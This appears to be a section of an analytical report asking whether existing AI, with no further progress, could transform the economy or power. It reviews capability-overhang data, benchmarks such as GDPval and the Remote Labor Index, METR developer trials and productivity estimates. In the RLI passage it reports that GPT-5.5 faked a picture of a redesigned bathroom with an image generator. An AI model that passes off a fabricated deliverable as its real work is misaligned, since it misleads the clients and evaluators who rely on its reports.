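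Both forecasts can be right if gains are small in the first decade and large in the second. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises other work in which Brynjolfsson argues that measured gains from a general-purpose technology arrive late because companies first have to spend heavily on reorganising themselves. The two sides may still disagree about how likely large gains in the second decade are, but Acemoglu's figure can't settle that because it covers only ten years.

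### The argument in numbered premises

With these tests, the sufficiency hypothesis becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Existing AI systems can do much more than people now use them for.
2. Their use can spread without further progress in algorithms or chip design.
3. The spread would pass the threshold for (a) wealth, (b) power within states or (c) world order.

If all three premises are true for at least one outcome, existing AI is sufficient for radical change of that kind. The conclusion can be much less likely than any single premise. Someone who gives the first premise a 70% chance, and each later one a 70% chance if those before it hold, should give the conclusion about 34%, which is enough to say that existing AI could bring about such a change but not that it probably would.

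The premises are hardest to meet for wealth. AI must be able to do a large share of the paid work that people still do, and many employers must each decide to use it and reorganise around it. Premise 3a also requires these changes to show up in national output or the labour share, not only in the accounts of a few companies. Electricity and steam took decades to have effects on that scale.

A radical change in power within a state requires much less. Premise 1 has to hold only for tasks such as identifying people, following their conversations, guarding buildings and keeping records. Premise 2 has to hold only for one government, which can order its own agencies to adopt a system whether or not it makes a profit. Premise 3b is the difficult one, because the ruler needs soldiers and officials to install the system meant to replace them, and they may realize this. Success would change only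 one country at first. If that country were small, the world's distribution of power would stay much the same unless other rulers did the same thing.

The requirements for a radical change in world order depend on what changes. A shift in trade, or in the economic ranking of states, would require AI to succeed commercially on a large scale, so the relevant evidence is much the same as for wealth. One nuclear power able to find and destroy its rival's weapons would be enough to threaten deterrence. Slow adoption by businesses would therefore be strong evidence against premise 3a within twenty years, but little evidence about what a single determined state could do with surveillance or weapons.

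## What current systems can do beyond their present use

The sufficiency hypothesis assumes that existing AI can do much more than people now use it for. OpenAI and others call this a "capability overhang", which OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them.

In an older sense, an "overhang" is a stock of spare inputs, such as computing power or data, that a breakthrough would suddenly make useful. Dafoe's "data overhang" of internet text is an example. Such inputs matter only if someone makes the breakthrough, which the hypothesis rules out. The premise therefore depends on the newer sense, in which people only have to make better use of the AI they already have.

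### OpenAI's measure of the gap

In January 2026, OpenAI tried to measure the gap between what its models can do and what people use them for from ChatGPT's records. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) treats the number of reasoning tokens as a proxy for how deeply someone uses the model. These tokens are the words and fragments of words that a reasoning model writes as it works through a hard question before answering. The main comparisons cover only subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, so that everyone counted had access to the same tools.

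Subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. They used almost three times as many per message, so they must also have sent more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times the typical subscriber's use, even without counting Codex, its engineers' main tool.

OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that subscribers in the leading ones used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, so wealth doesn't explain the ranking. OpenAI cautions that subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually heavy users, because a twenty-dollar subscription takes a larger share of income there.

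George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, went further in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), writing that these differences "already translate into real productivity gains". The nearest evidence in OpenAI's report is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features said they saved more time. People whose work suits AI would probably use it more and save more time, so the survey can't show that everyone else would gain as much by copying them.

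*OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, raises similar doubts. It points out that nobody can infer a productivity gain from token counts, let alone its cause, and that OpenAI can't see how much people in each country use its rivals' models. OpenAI reported that 19% of active users on its plan for large companies had never tried data analysis, but heise suggests that some of them may have no data to analyse. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the matter, because it sells the products it says people should use more.

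A more basic problem is that the sevenfold figure compares some users with others, not use with ability. The gap may reflect little unused ability if the median subscriber simply has easier questions, but the true overhang is much larger than sevenfold if even the heaviest users ask for far less than the models could do. OpenAI believes that even the heaviest users ask for too little, and admits that its measure doesn't capture the most the models can do. Measuring that requires giving the models real work and judging the results.

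### Patel's objection

Use may also be low because the models are less useful than they look. In June 2025, Patel (2025) argued that Fortune 500 companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because management was stodgy.

His evidence came from work on his own podcast. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays. Language models ought to be very good at these short, self-contained, text-in, text-out tasks, but he rated the results five out of ten.

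Patel's human editors had become extremely good at the same kind of work by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience liked and improving how they worked from day to day. He thinks this kind of learning, more than raw intelligence, is the main reason people are useful. A language model may start out better than the average person at a task, but its weights stay the same however long someone works with it. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

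Patel then considered ways around the problem. He compared writing better instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student longer notes. A model does improve within a session. After he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions for the rest of his essay, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Software can summarise a long session so that the model can carry on, but the summary may leave out why a decision was made, and Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that Patel had worked out with it earlier. Fine-tuning could change the model's weights, but someone would have to build a separate training exercise for every small part of an editor's job.

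He concluded that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. AI would do many subtasks fairly well, but companies would still need people to do the jobs, and more training data would do little to change this.

Patel's limit is more compatible with the sufficiency hypothesis than he seems to intend. If half of all jobs are white-collar, a quarter of them is one job in eight, and an economy that lost anything like that many without replacing them would be in serious trouble. The hypothesis can hold even if, as Patel says, existing AI couldn't take over most office work.

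### Replies to Patel

Some of the replies depend on further progress, so they don't support the hypothesis. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the limitation might last until someone discovers "a magic trick". Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario AI 2027, gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research before then.

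In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi thought Patel was wrong about the models that already existed and had tried only a small part of what was possible with them. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach the model his style, Patel could supply a collection of them at the start of every session. If Claude Code keeps undoing an optimisation, a comment in the code could explain why it is there, as programmers do to warn each other. A user can also restart the same model from the same state as often as they like, which a saxophone teacher can't do with a student. These remedies change only the instructions, memory and tools around the model, so the build-out version allows them.

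Zvi also compared what employers invest in people and in AI. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency, and in many other jobs, new employees spend years costing more than they bring in. Few companies would spend like that on adapting a model when a better one will soon replace it. Zvi argued that the investment would start to make sense if progress stalled. A freeze could therefore increase what people get from existing AI, by giving them a reason to adapt it instead of waiting for a better model.

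Another commentator, Rohit, asked whether large economic effects require humanlike labour, or whether companies could arrange their work around the labour that AI does provide. Factories got most of their gains from electricity by rearranging their work around it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Patel that mass automation of office work was unlikely without further progress. But he thought that simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, which only the retraining version of "no further progress" allows, would have solved the podcast problems, though nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. For most useful tasks, he thought the models of mid-2025 failed instead because they were bad agents or just confused. He said AI learns less from experience than people do because it is worse at telling whether it has done something well and needs more examples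 to learn the same thing. He considered both to be differences of degree that were shrinking.

Patel (2025) held to his view later that year in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointing to the many companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that developers would not need to train models in these skills beforehand if they were close to a system that learns as people do. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with him about the bottleneck. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

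Developers have since made progress on part of the problem without changing how models learn. When a long session in Codex exceeds what the model can read at once, OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes and search the earlier messages and test results, including details it left out of its notes. This directly addresses Patel's complaint about the forgotten optimisation. It helps much less with the problem of the saxophone student, because a model that can look up every past correction still has to work out what they have in common.

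### Tests of whole pieces of work

Patel's podcast is a single workplace, and the models have improved since he wrote. Several organisations have tested AI on much broader samples of paid work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three of these tests for Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress.

| | Remote Labor Index (RLI) | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
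|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 real freelance projects | 480 tasks that experts devised | 1,320 tasks that experts devised |
| Type of work | Mostly design, video and other multimedia | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Marking | Experts compare with a person's work | An AI model applies a marking scheme | Experts compare with a person's work |
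| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

How well current AI compares with professionals depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did at least as well as professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks but only 2.5% of RLI projects, though the two tests used different settings of the model.

OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark from occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment using a price list and international standards. Experts choose between the AI's file and a professional's, or call it a tie. The top-scoring AI won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, for a score of 74%.

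These tasks are much better defined than the jobs they come from. The model receives complete instructions and never has to ask a manager what they meant, find the right file among hundreds or remember a company policy. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the tasks call for work as of a past date, so a model might look up what actually happened. They could not tell whether the experts judged as paying customers would or were swayed by appearance. The percentage also doesn't show how bad the losing entries were, which matters a great deal to anyone considering using AI without checking its work.

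The Remote Labor Index (RLI) sets a higher standard. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced it with projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. An agent gets the client's brief and files. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators then vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. Early agents mostly failed because their work was amateurish or unfinished. Some delivered corrupt files or drew a house whose design changed between views. These early agents did best at sound effects, logos, reports and finding data.

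The best RLI score has since risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that score, along with 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The Center, which developed RLI with Scale AI, also published a ring design, an animated advertisement and an architect's floor plan by Fable 5. All three were better than earlier models' attempts, but none would have passed as finished work. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake its picture of a redesigned bathroom, and its actual 3D model was crude.

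Some of the increase came from better harnesses. In the first tests, agents had an hour per project, a budget of $30 and little of the software they needed. Later agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts, and Fable 5 could spend $150. Low scores were therefore partly due to a poor setup, which people could still improve under the build-out version.

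If Fable 5 used its full budget on every RLI project, each accepted project would cost about $950 in computing, including the cost of failed attempts. The freelancers charged about $633 on average. The real computing cost is lower because many attempts use less than the full budget. A client could also avoid most of the failures by giving AI only the projects that suit it, but someone would have to work out which those are.

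RLI covers a limited part of remote work. Scale AI excluded projects that involve physical work, dealing with clients or results that take a long time to appear. Evaluators had to be able to judge the output by looking or listening, so multimedia dominates. With only 240 projects, chance could move a score of 15.8% by four or five points in either direction. Scale AI's rankings end with Fable 5, so newer models such as Astra have no score.

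Newer models have done well on other tests. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on APEX-Agents in September 2026. Mercor, which built the benchmark, had revised it since February, so this score is not directly comparable with the earlier 30%. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4% but passed only 45.9% of the tasks. The score presumably gives credit for partly finished work, which an employer may find useful but somebody still has to complete.

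Epoch AI's test of its own work addresses Patel's complaint most directly, because models have to gather context and handle the same complications as the staff. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) collected employees' regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded AI by the standards they apply to people. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong (2026) later reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small organisation, but its work is mostly research done on computers, which should suit AI better than most jobs.

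### Software developers

Current models are strongest at programming, where researchers have also compared people working with and without AI. In METR's first trial, as Willison describes it, 16 experienced developers worked on tasks from their own open-source projects, which they knew well. METR decided at random whether AI was allowed on each task, because developers might otherwise save AI for the tasks it suits best. The developers thought AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down.

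The follow-up trial, which began in August 2025, gave a less clear result. METR recruited new developers alongside those who returned, and estimates that the new developers took 4% less time with AI, with an uncertainty interval from 15% less to 9% more. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall. The estimated speed-up was 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a large benefit, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

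*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) stresses that the trial broke down because developers had come to rely on AI so much that they refused to work without it, so METR could not form a proper comparison group. METR suspects that these developers had the most to gain from AI, but their reluctance doesn't prove it, since developers in the first trial had also believed that AI was helping. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data was "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

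People's own estimates are far higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent said that AI tools had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable and made them three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers had been. Greater speed does not necessarily add as much value, since someone who writes three times as much code may spend the extra time on features that matter less.

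The trials do not directly test what a model can do alone. Explaining a project to a model may slow down a developer who has worked on it for years, even if the same model would greatly help a newcomer. But the trials make it hard to argue that high benchmark scores automatically lead to faster work, even for skilled users.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR measures what AI models can do unaided by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It gives models many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to show how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic reports a 50% horizon of twelve hours for Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon, at which a model succeeds four times in five, is much shorter.

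How much shorter the horizon gets at higher reliability depends on how errors build up. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every hour's worth of work, a 50% horizon of twelve hours would mean an 80% horizon of a little under four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. The real gaps between these horizons may be even larger. In its January report, OpenAI cited METR for the claim that the best models could reliably do tasks of more than 30 minutes. That looks like an 80% figure, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5, by then five months old, a 50% horizon of more than three and a half hours.

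In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. If AI progress stopped in late 2026, the time horizons of the newest models would therefore be unknown.

Longer horizons in software may not carry over to other work. When the Center for AI Safety sorted RLI projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, models did no worse on the longer ones. Models still can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they can do in minutes some digital art and programming that takes a person hours. A twelve-hour horizon for code is therefore little guide to whether AI can do twelve hours of an architect's work.

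### A job of twenty steps

Small error rates compound quickly in long jobs. Suppose a job has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. With no checking, the chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Now suppose a checker reviews each step, and the agent retries once when the checker finds a mistake. If the checker catches a share *c* of mistakes and never rejects a correct step, each step ends up right with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × *c* × 0.95.

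| Mistakes the check catches | Each step ends up right | The whole job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| Four in five | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

The same agent goes from failing most of the time to succeeding 19 times in 20, with no change to its weights. This is the strongest argument for the build-out version, and it is why harnesses matter so much.

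A check on the finished job can work nearly as well. If a reliable test can show whether the result is right, the agent can start again after each failure, and five attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success. Programmers often have such tests. Starting again is harder when a company has already sent the wrong payment or emailed the wrong customer.

Retrying helps only if the next attempt has a real chance of going better. Suppose half the agent's mistakes come from things it cannot do, so it fails 2.5% of steps however often it tries. Even with perfect checking and unlimited retries, it then completes the 20-step job only 60% of the time. Patel's objection applies here, because a person who fails at something on Monday may have learned to do it by Friday, whereas a frozen model will keep failing unless someone changes its instructions or tools.

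The check can also be wrong. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for RLI and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for earlier models matched that of human reviewers. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, though people had accepted only 6.25%. At least 65% of the work it accepted therefore fell short of the human standard. The Center explains that a judge has to open each project in professional software and inspect it, which current agents do badly. Still, work improved when a critic agent reviewed drafts, so an imperfect check can help an agent even if it can't replace the client's judgment.

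People can do the checking instead, and the time saved then depends on how long checking takes. In the example, the agent makes one mistake per 20-step job on average. If checking a step takes a person a quarter as long as doing it, checking all 20 steps and redoing the faulty one takes as long as doing six steps, which saves 70% of the time. If checking takes three-quarters as long, the saving is only 20%.

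An AI that makes mistakes is still worth using if it makes fewer than people do. Even accountants at a prestigious firm forgot to include Zvi's city tax, he recalls. For many office jobs, though, nobody has measured how often people get the whole task right, so it is hard to say how good AI would have to be.

### Where existing AI has ability to spare

The premise is most convincing for work that comes with complete instructions and is easy to check. This includes much programming and many of the reports, spreadsheets and quotes in GDPval. But people already use much of AI's programming ability. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so the unused part must lie mainly in other companies, whose old software and security rules may be harder to work with. Research and writing in ordinary offices probably offer more room, because some workers haven't tried the tools available to them. OpenAI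 found that 14% of active users on its plan for large companies had never used a reasoning model.

For design, video and architecture, the evidence supports a much weaker version of the premise. Fable 5 could replace the freelancer on about one RLI project in six, but a client would need to be good at judging such work to tell which one. AI drafts may still save a professional time on the other five, but RLI doesn't measure time saved.

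There is little evidence that existing AI could do whole jobs that depend on months of accumulated knowledge. Epoch's results are the best evidence on this, and even the newest models fell short of its standard for employees. Better memory and instructions might close some of the gap, as Zvi expects, but the tests so far can't show how much. They also leave out most work that involves clients, requires physical skill or risks irreversible mistakes.

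AI used for surveillance or weapons may not need to be as accurate as AI used for commercial work. A client will reject a floor plan with one wall in the wrong place, but a government looking for dissidents may accept a system that is often wrong, because other people suffer the consequences of its mistakes.

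## How much output existing AI could add

A lawyer who can draft contracts in half the time will not necessarily complete twice as many. Her clients may not want more contracts, or the negotiations may take as long as before. To estimate how much existing AI could add to national output, economists have to work out how time saved on single tasks like this affects the whole economy.

Many estimates start with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a factory doubles its workers and machines and makes twice as much, its TFP stays the same. If the same workers and machines make 3% more, its TFP rises by 3%. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour, so it also rises when companies buy their workers more equipment.

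### Hulten's theorem

A result named after the economist Charles Hulten gives a simple rule:

TFP gain ≈ share of costs affected × cost saving

Suppose AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 30%, and those tasks account for 10% of all costs in the economy. TFP then rises by about 3%, because the economy can make everything it made before for 3% less and use the savings to make more. The tasks' share of costs already reflects how much the economy depends on them, so there is no need to trace how cheaper bookkeeping, for example, affects steelmakers and how cheaper steel affects carmakers.

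The rule assumes competitive markets and works best for small changes. When a task becomes much cheaper, its share of costs usually changes too, so the simple multiplication can give a very inaccurate estimate.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this rule and four numbers to estimate how much AI would add to American productivity over ten years.

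| Factor | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks exposed to AI, weighted by wages | 20% | Ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, with help from GPT-4 |
| Exposed tasks worth giving to AI | 23% | A study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues |
| Labour cost saved on those tasks | 27% | Average of two studies of early AI assistants |
| Labour's share of costs | About 53% | Industry data |

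The last two factors give an overall cost saving of 14.4%. Multiplying 20% by 23% by 14.4% gives a total of 0.66% for the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. A draft from April 2024 had put the total at 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the draft, warned readers not to mistake the 0.71% for an annual figure.

Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high, because the studies had looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, the right answer depends on context and there may be no clear measure of success. He classed at most 73% of the exposed tasks as easy and assumed AI would save only a quarter as much on the others, which reduces the total to 0.53%. GDP would grow somewhat more than TFP, because companies would also invest more, and his highest estimate was about 1.56% over the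 ten years.

These figures are an approximate test of the sufficiency hypothesis with an early stop date. The cost savings come from two studies published in 2023, one of people writing with ChatGPT and one of customer-service workers using an AI assistant, but Acemoglu's measure of exposure already allowed for some expected improvements in AI. An estimate for late 2026 should be higher, because AI agents can now finish tasks that the assistants of 2023 could only help with.

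The 23% is the weakest of the four numbers because it comes from research on image recognition, and a company can start using a language model without building a new system for each task. But even if every exposed task were worth giving to AI, the gain would be only 2.9% in ten years using Acemoglu's other numbers.

Other economists have obtained much larger gains from similar methods. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of the evidence Acemoglu chose and estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, about ten times his figure. The theorem therefore doesn't settle much by itself, because the result depends on how much work AI can do and how much it saves.

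### An estimate from 100,000 conversations

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, tried to measure both from Anthropic's usage records. They sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and its estimates implied a time saving of about 80%.

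The time saved varied a lot by task. Compiling information from reports took about 95% less time, but checking diagnostic images took only 20% less, probably because experts already do it quickly. In one extreme case, teachers took 11 minutes to develop curriculum materials that, by Claude's estimate, would otherwise have taken four and a half hours.

Tamkin and McCrory extrapolated from conversations to the economy by matching them to a standard list of the tasks in each American occupation. Claude estimated how workers divide their time among these tasks, and the researchers weighted each occupation by its share of total wages. They assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the sample.

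They calculated that if AI spread through the whole economy over ten years, American labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster, roughly doubling its recent growth rate. Total factor productivity would grow about 1.1 points a year faster. Software developers would account for 19% of the gain in labour productivity, while restaurants, construction and shops would contribute little.

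The calculation holds fixed both what the models can do and how well people use them. Its assumptions are therefore close to those of the strict version of the sufficiency hypothesis, with AI progress stopping in late 2025. An extra 1.8 percentage points of growth a year would leave output per worker about 20% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. That is just below the 22% threshold for radical change in wealth, which is the gain from one extra point a year over twenty years.

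### What the conversations don't show

The estimate depends on Claude's judgement of how much time Claude saved. Tamkin and McCrory checked part of this by giving Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 real software tasks. Its estimates of how long they took had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. (A perfect ranking from shortest to longest would score 1.) This is respectable, but it doesn't test whether Claude can judge how much AI shortened a task. In METR's first trial, even experienced developers misjudged how much AI had shortened their own work.

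The transcripts also leave out any work done after the conversation ends. If a lawyer spends an hour checking a contract that Claude drafted in five minutes, the hour isn't counted. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that some found AI made people slower.

Some conversations presumably also produced nothing useful. If a third of the tasks failed and saved no time, the extra growth would fall from 1.8 to about 1.2 percentage points a year. It would fall further if the failed attempts wasted people's time.

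The problem is worse because people tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. A manager might use it to compare two simple investments but decide on a difficult one without it. The method still applies the saving from the first case to both.

The estimate could also be too low. The sample probably missed many tasks that AI could do, because few people had tried using it for them. Companies could get more from the same models by using them better or reorganising around them, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method leaves out these gains.

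### Why the estimates differ sixteenfold

Tamkin and McCrory's TFP gain adds up to about 11% over ten years, roughly sixteen times Acemoglu's 0.66%. If an 80% saving is typical, their results imply that AI speeds up work accounting for about 11% of wages.

| | Acemoglu | Tamkin and McCrory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wages affected | 4.6% | About 11% |
| Saving on the affected work | 27% | About 80% |
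| How the saving enters the calculation | 0.27 | 1.61 |
| Labour's share | About 53% | About 60% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | About 11% |

Most of the difference comes from the size of the saving each estimate uses. Someone who needs 80% less time for a task can do five times as much of it, so Tamkin and McCrory use the natural logarithm of five, 1.61. Acemoglu uses a saving of 0.27 directly. If AI saved only 27% of the time on the work that Tamkin and McCrory counted, their method would give about 0.35 extra percentage points of labour productivity growth a year instead of 1.8.

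Using the logarithm also means assuming that when a task becomes cheaper, the economy does a lot more of it. But a company that can prepare invoices in a fifth of the time doesn't usually send five times as many.

### What would happen if software were free

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that we each have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. For example, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

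Jones and Tonetti work out what this means for software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. If AI could produce unlimited software at no cost, everything else would still limit total output, so the gain would depend on how far people could use software in place of other things.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5 and software becomes 10% cheaper relative to other inputs, businesses use about 5% more of it relative to those inputs. If σ is zero, they use inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs exactly one engine. For values of σ below one, with *s* as software's share of the economy, the formula is:

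output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

If *s* is 2% and σ is 0.5, output rises by 2%. If σ is zero, output doesn't rise, because extra software is useless without more of the other inputs.

This formula holds the rest of the economy's inputs fixed, so it leaves out anything programmers might produce in other jobs. If they and their equipment moved to other work and were just as productive there, the other inputs would grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). The exponent would then become 1 ÷ (1 − σ), and free software would raise output by 2.0% when σ is zero and by 4.1% when σ is 0.5.

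Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. The table shows what the two formulas give in each case.

| Elasticity (σ) | Free software, nobody moves | Free software, everyone moves | Free cognitive work, nobody moves | Free cognitive work, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
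| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |

The gain for software is small whatever we assume, but the gain for cognitive work depends heavily on what happens to the people whose jobs AI takes over. The 19% figure leaves out everything those people go on to produce, though the blog Conversable Economist also reports it from Jones's essay and cites it as a reason to expect modest growth. The 78% figure is too high because it assumes that an accountant can become an equally productive electrician and that there will be enough tools and vans for all the new electricians.

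Existing AI can't do all cognitive work, let alone unlimited amounts of it, so neither figure is a forecast of its effect. Still, the table makes it hard to believe that AI could radically change total wealth by transforming only a few industries, however completely.

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ. To support a low value, they cite Young, who estimated the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5. Nobody has measured it for the tasks that language models do. AI could also make substitution easier, for example if customers accept a chatbot in place of a visit to a branch.

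The same reasoning reduces Tamkin and McCrory's estimate. Suppose AI makes 11% of work five times as fast and workers can move freely to other tasks. Output per worker rises by about 19% if σ is 1, as using the logarithm assumes, by 13% if σ is 0.5, and by 10% if σ is 0. Spread over ten years, a 19% rise adds 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, and a 10% rise adds 0.9.

### A gain that happens once

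Past automation kept raising productivity because the machines kept improving. Jones and Tonetti argue that companies usually replace a worker with a machine when the two cost about the same, so the switch adds almost nothing to productivity at first. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine improves much faster than the worker would have. They estimate that machines in American private business have improved at the tasks they do at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have since 1950.

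A freeze in AI progress would remove most of that later benefit. A company that gave its bookkeeping to a frozen model would save money in the year it switched, but the model would be no better ten years later. Existing AI could still produce a large gain if it already costs much less than the people who still do the same work. The economic case depends on this gap, called a capability overhang, because without it further deployment would replace workers with software that costs about as much.

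Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines continued to improve, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Automating new tasks was evidently important, which supports the sufficiency hypothesis, but the machines were still improving as they spread to those tasks.

These estimates are uncertain. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how fast companies automated tasks. If the true rate was half their estimate, the 3.6-point advantage of machines would fall to a lower bound of 0.1 points.

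### From a faster task to a finished product

In programming, a large speedup on some tasks could produce a much smaller increase in finished work. According to Claude's estimates, programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. If AI made all of that five times as fast, a programmer could finish about 1.4 times as many projects. Testing, meetings and documentation would take up most of the remaining time unless AI sped those up as well.

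Anthropic cites a randomised trial in which developers building complete software features saved no time with AI, although AI often saves a lot of time on individual programming tasks. We would expect this result if developers spent the time they saved on checking code, fixing it and fitting it into the rest of the program. AI could still speed up finished software in other cases.

Anthropic's models haven't improved nearly as fast as its staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work would suggest. The staff probably overestimated the speedup, but bottlenecks may also help explain the gap. Experiments need computing time, and researchers still have to decide which ones to run.

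Even a finished product adds little if nobody needs it. Someone who uses AI to make ten apps instead of one has not produced ten times the value if the same few people use them. The workers in METR's survey likewise reported a larger gain in speed than in value.

In other jobs, the weak links are tasks that language models can't do at all. A home inspector can have AI write the report but still has to drive to the house and look at the roof. Teachers use Claude to plan lessons, but someone has to keep order in the classroom. Workers may spend some of the time they save on doing these tasks better, but a calmer classroom would hardly show up in GDP.

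### How much work AI would have to save

If the economy can't easily do more of one task in place of another, AI would have to save about 18% of all paid working time, after allowing for checking and mistakes, to reach the 22% threshold. People would have to spend the saved time on equally productive work, and companies would have to buy the equipment for it.

Acemoglu's figures imply that AI would save about 1.2% of working time (27% of the time spent on 4.6% of the work). Tamkin and McCrory's imply about 9%. Their estimate would therefore have to double, even before subtracting failed tasks and the work people do after the conversation.

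How much work AI would have to do to reach the threshold depends heavily on how long people spend checking its output. In the earlier example of a 20-step job, an agent saved 70% of a person's time if checking a step took a quarter as long as doing it. At that rate, AI would have to do about 26% of all paid work. If checking took three-quarters as long, the saving would be only 20%, and AI would have to do 90% of all paid work, which is impossible without robots.

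A figure of 26% is high but not absurd for the AI of late 2026. If cognitive work earns half of all wages, as Jones and Tonetti assume, AI would have to do about half of that work to reach it. AI looks suited to programming and to many reports and spreadsheets, but its poor results on design projects and whole jobs suggest that it is not suited to much of the rest. Better harnesses would help by reducing how much people have to check, so the build-out version is much more likely to reach the threshold than the strict one.

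### AI in the productivity statistics

According to Anthropic, American labour productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since 2019, compared with 2.1% a year since 1947. The average since 2019 shows no sign of an AI boom, but it includes several years before most companies had used a language model, so it could hide a recent acceleration.

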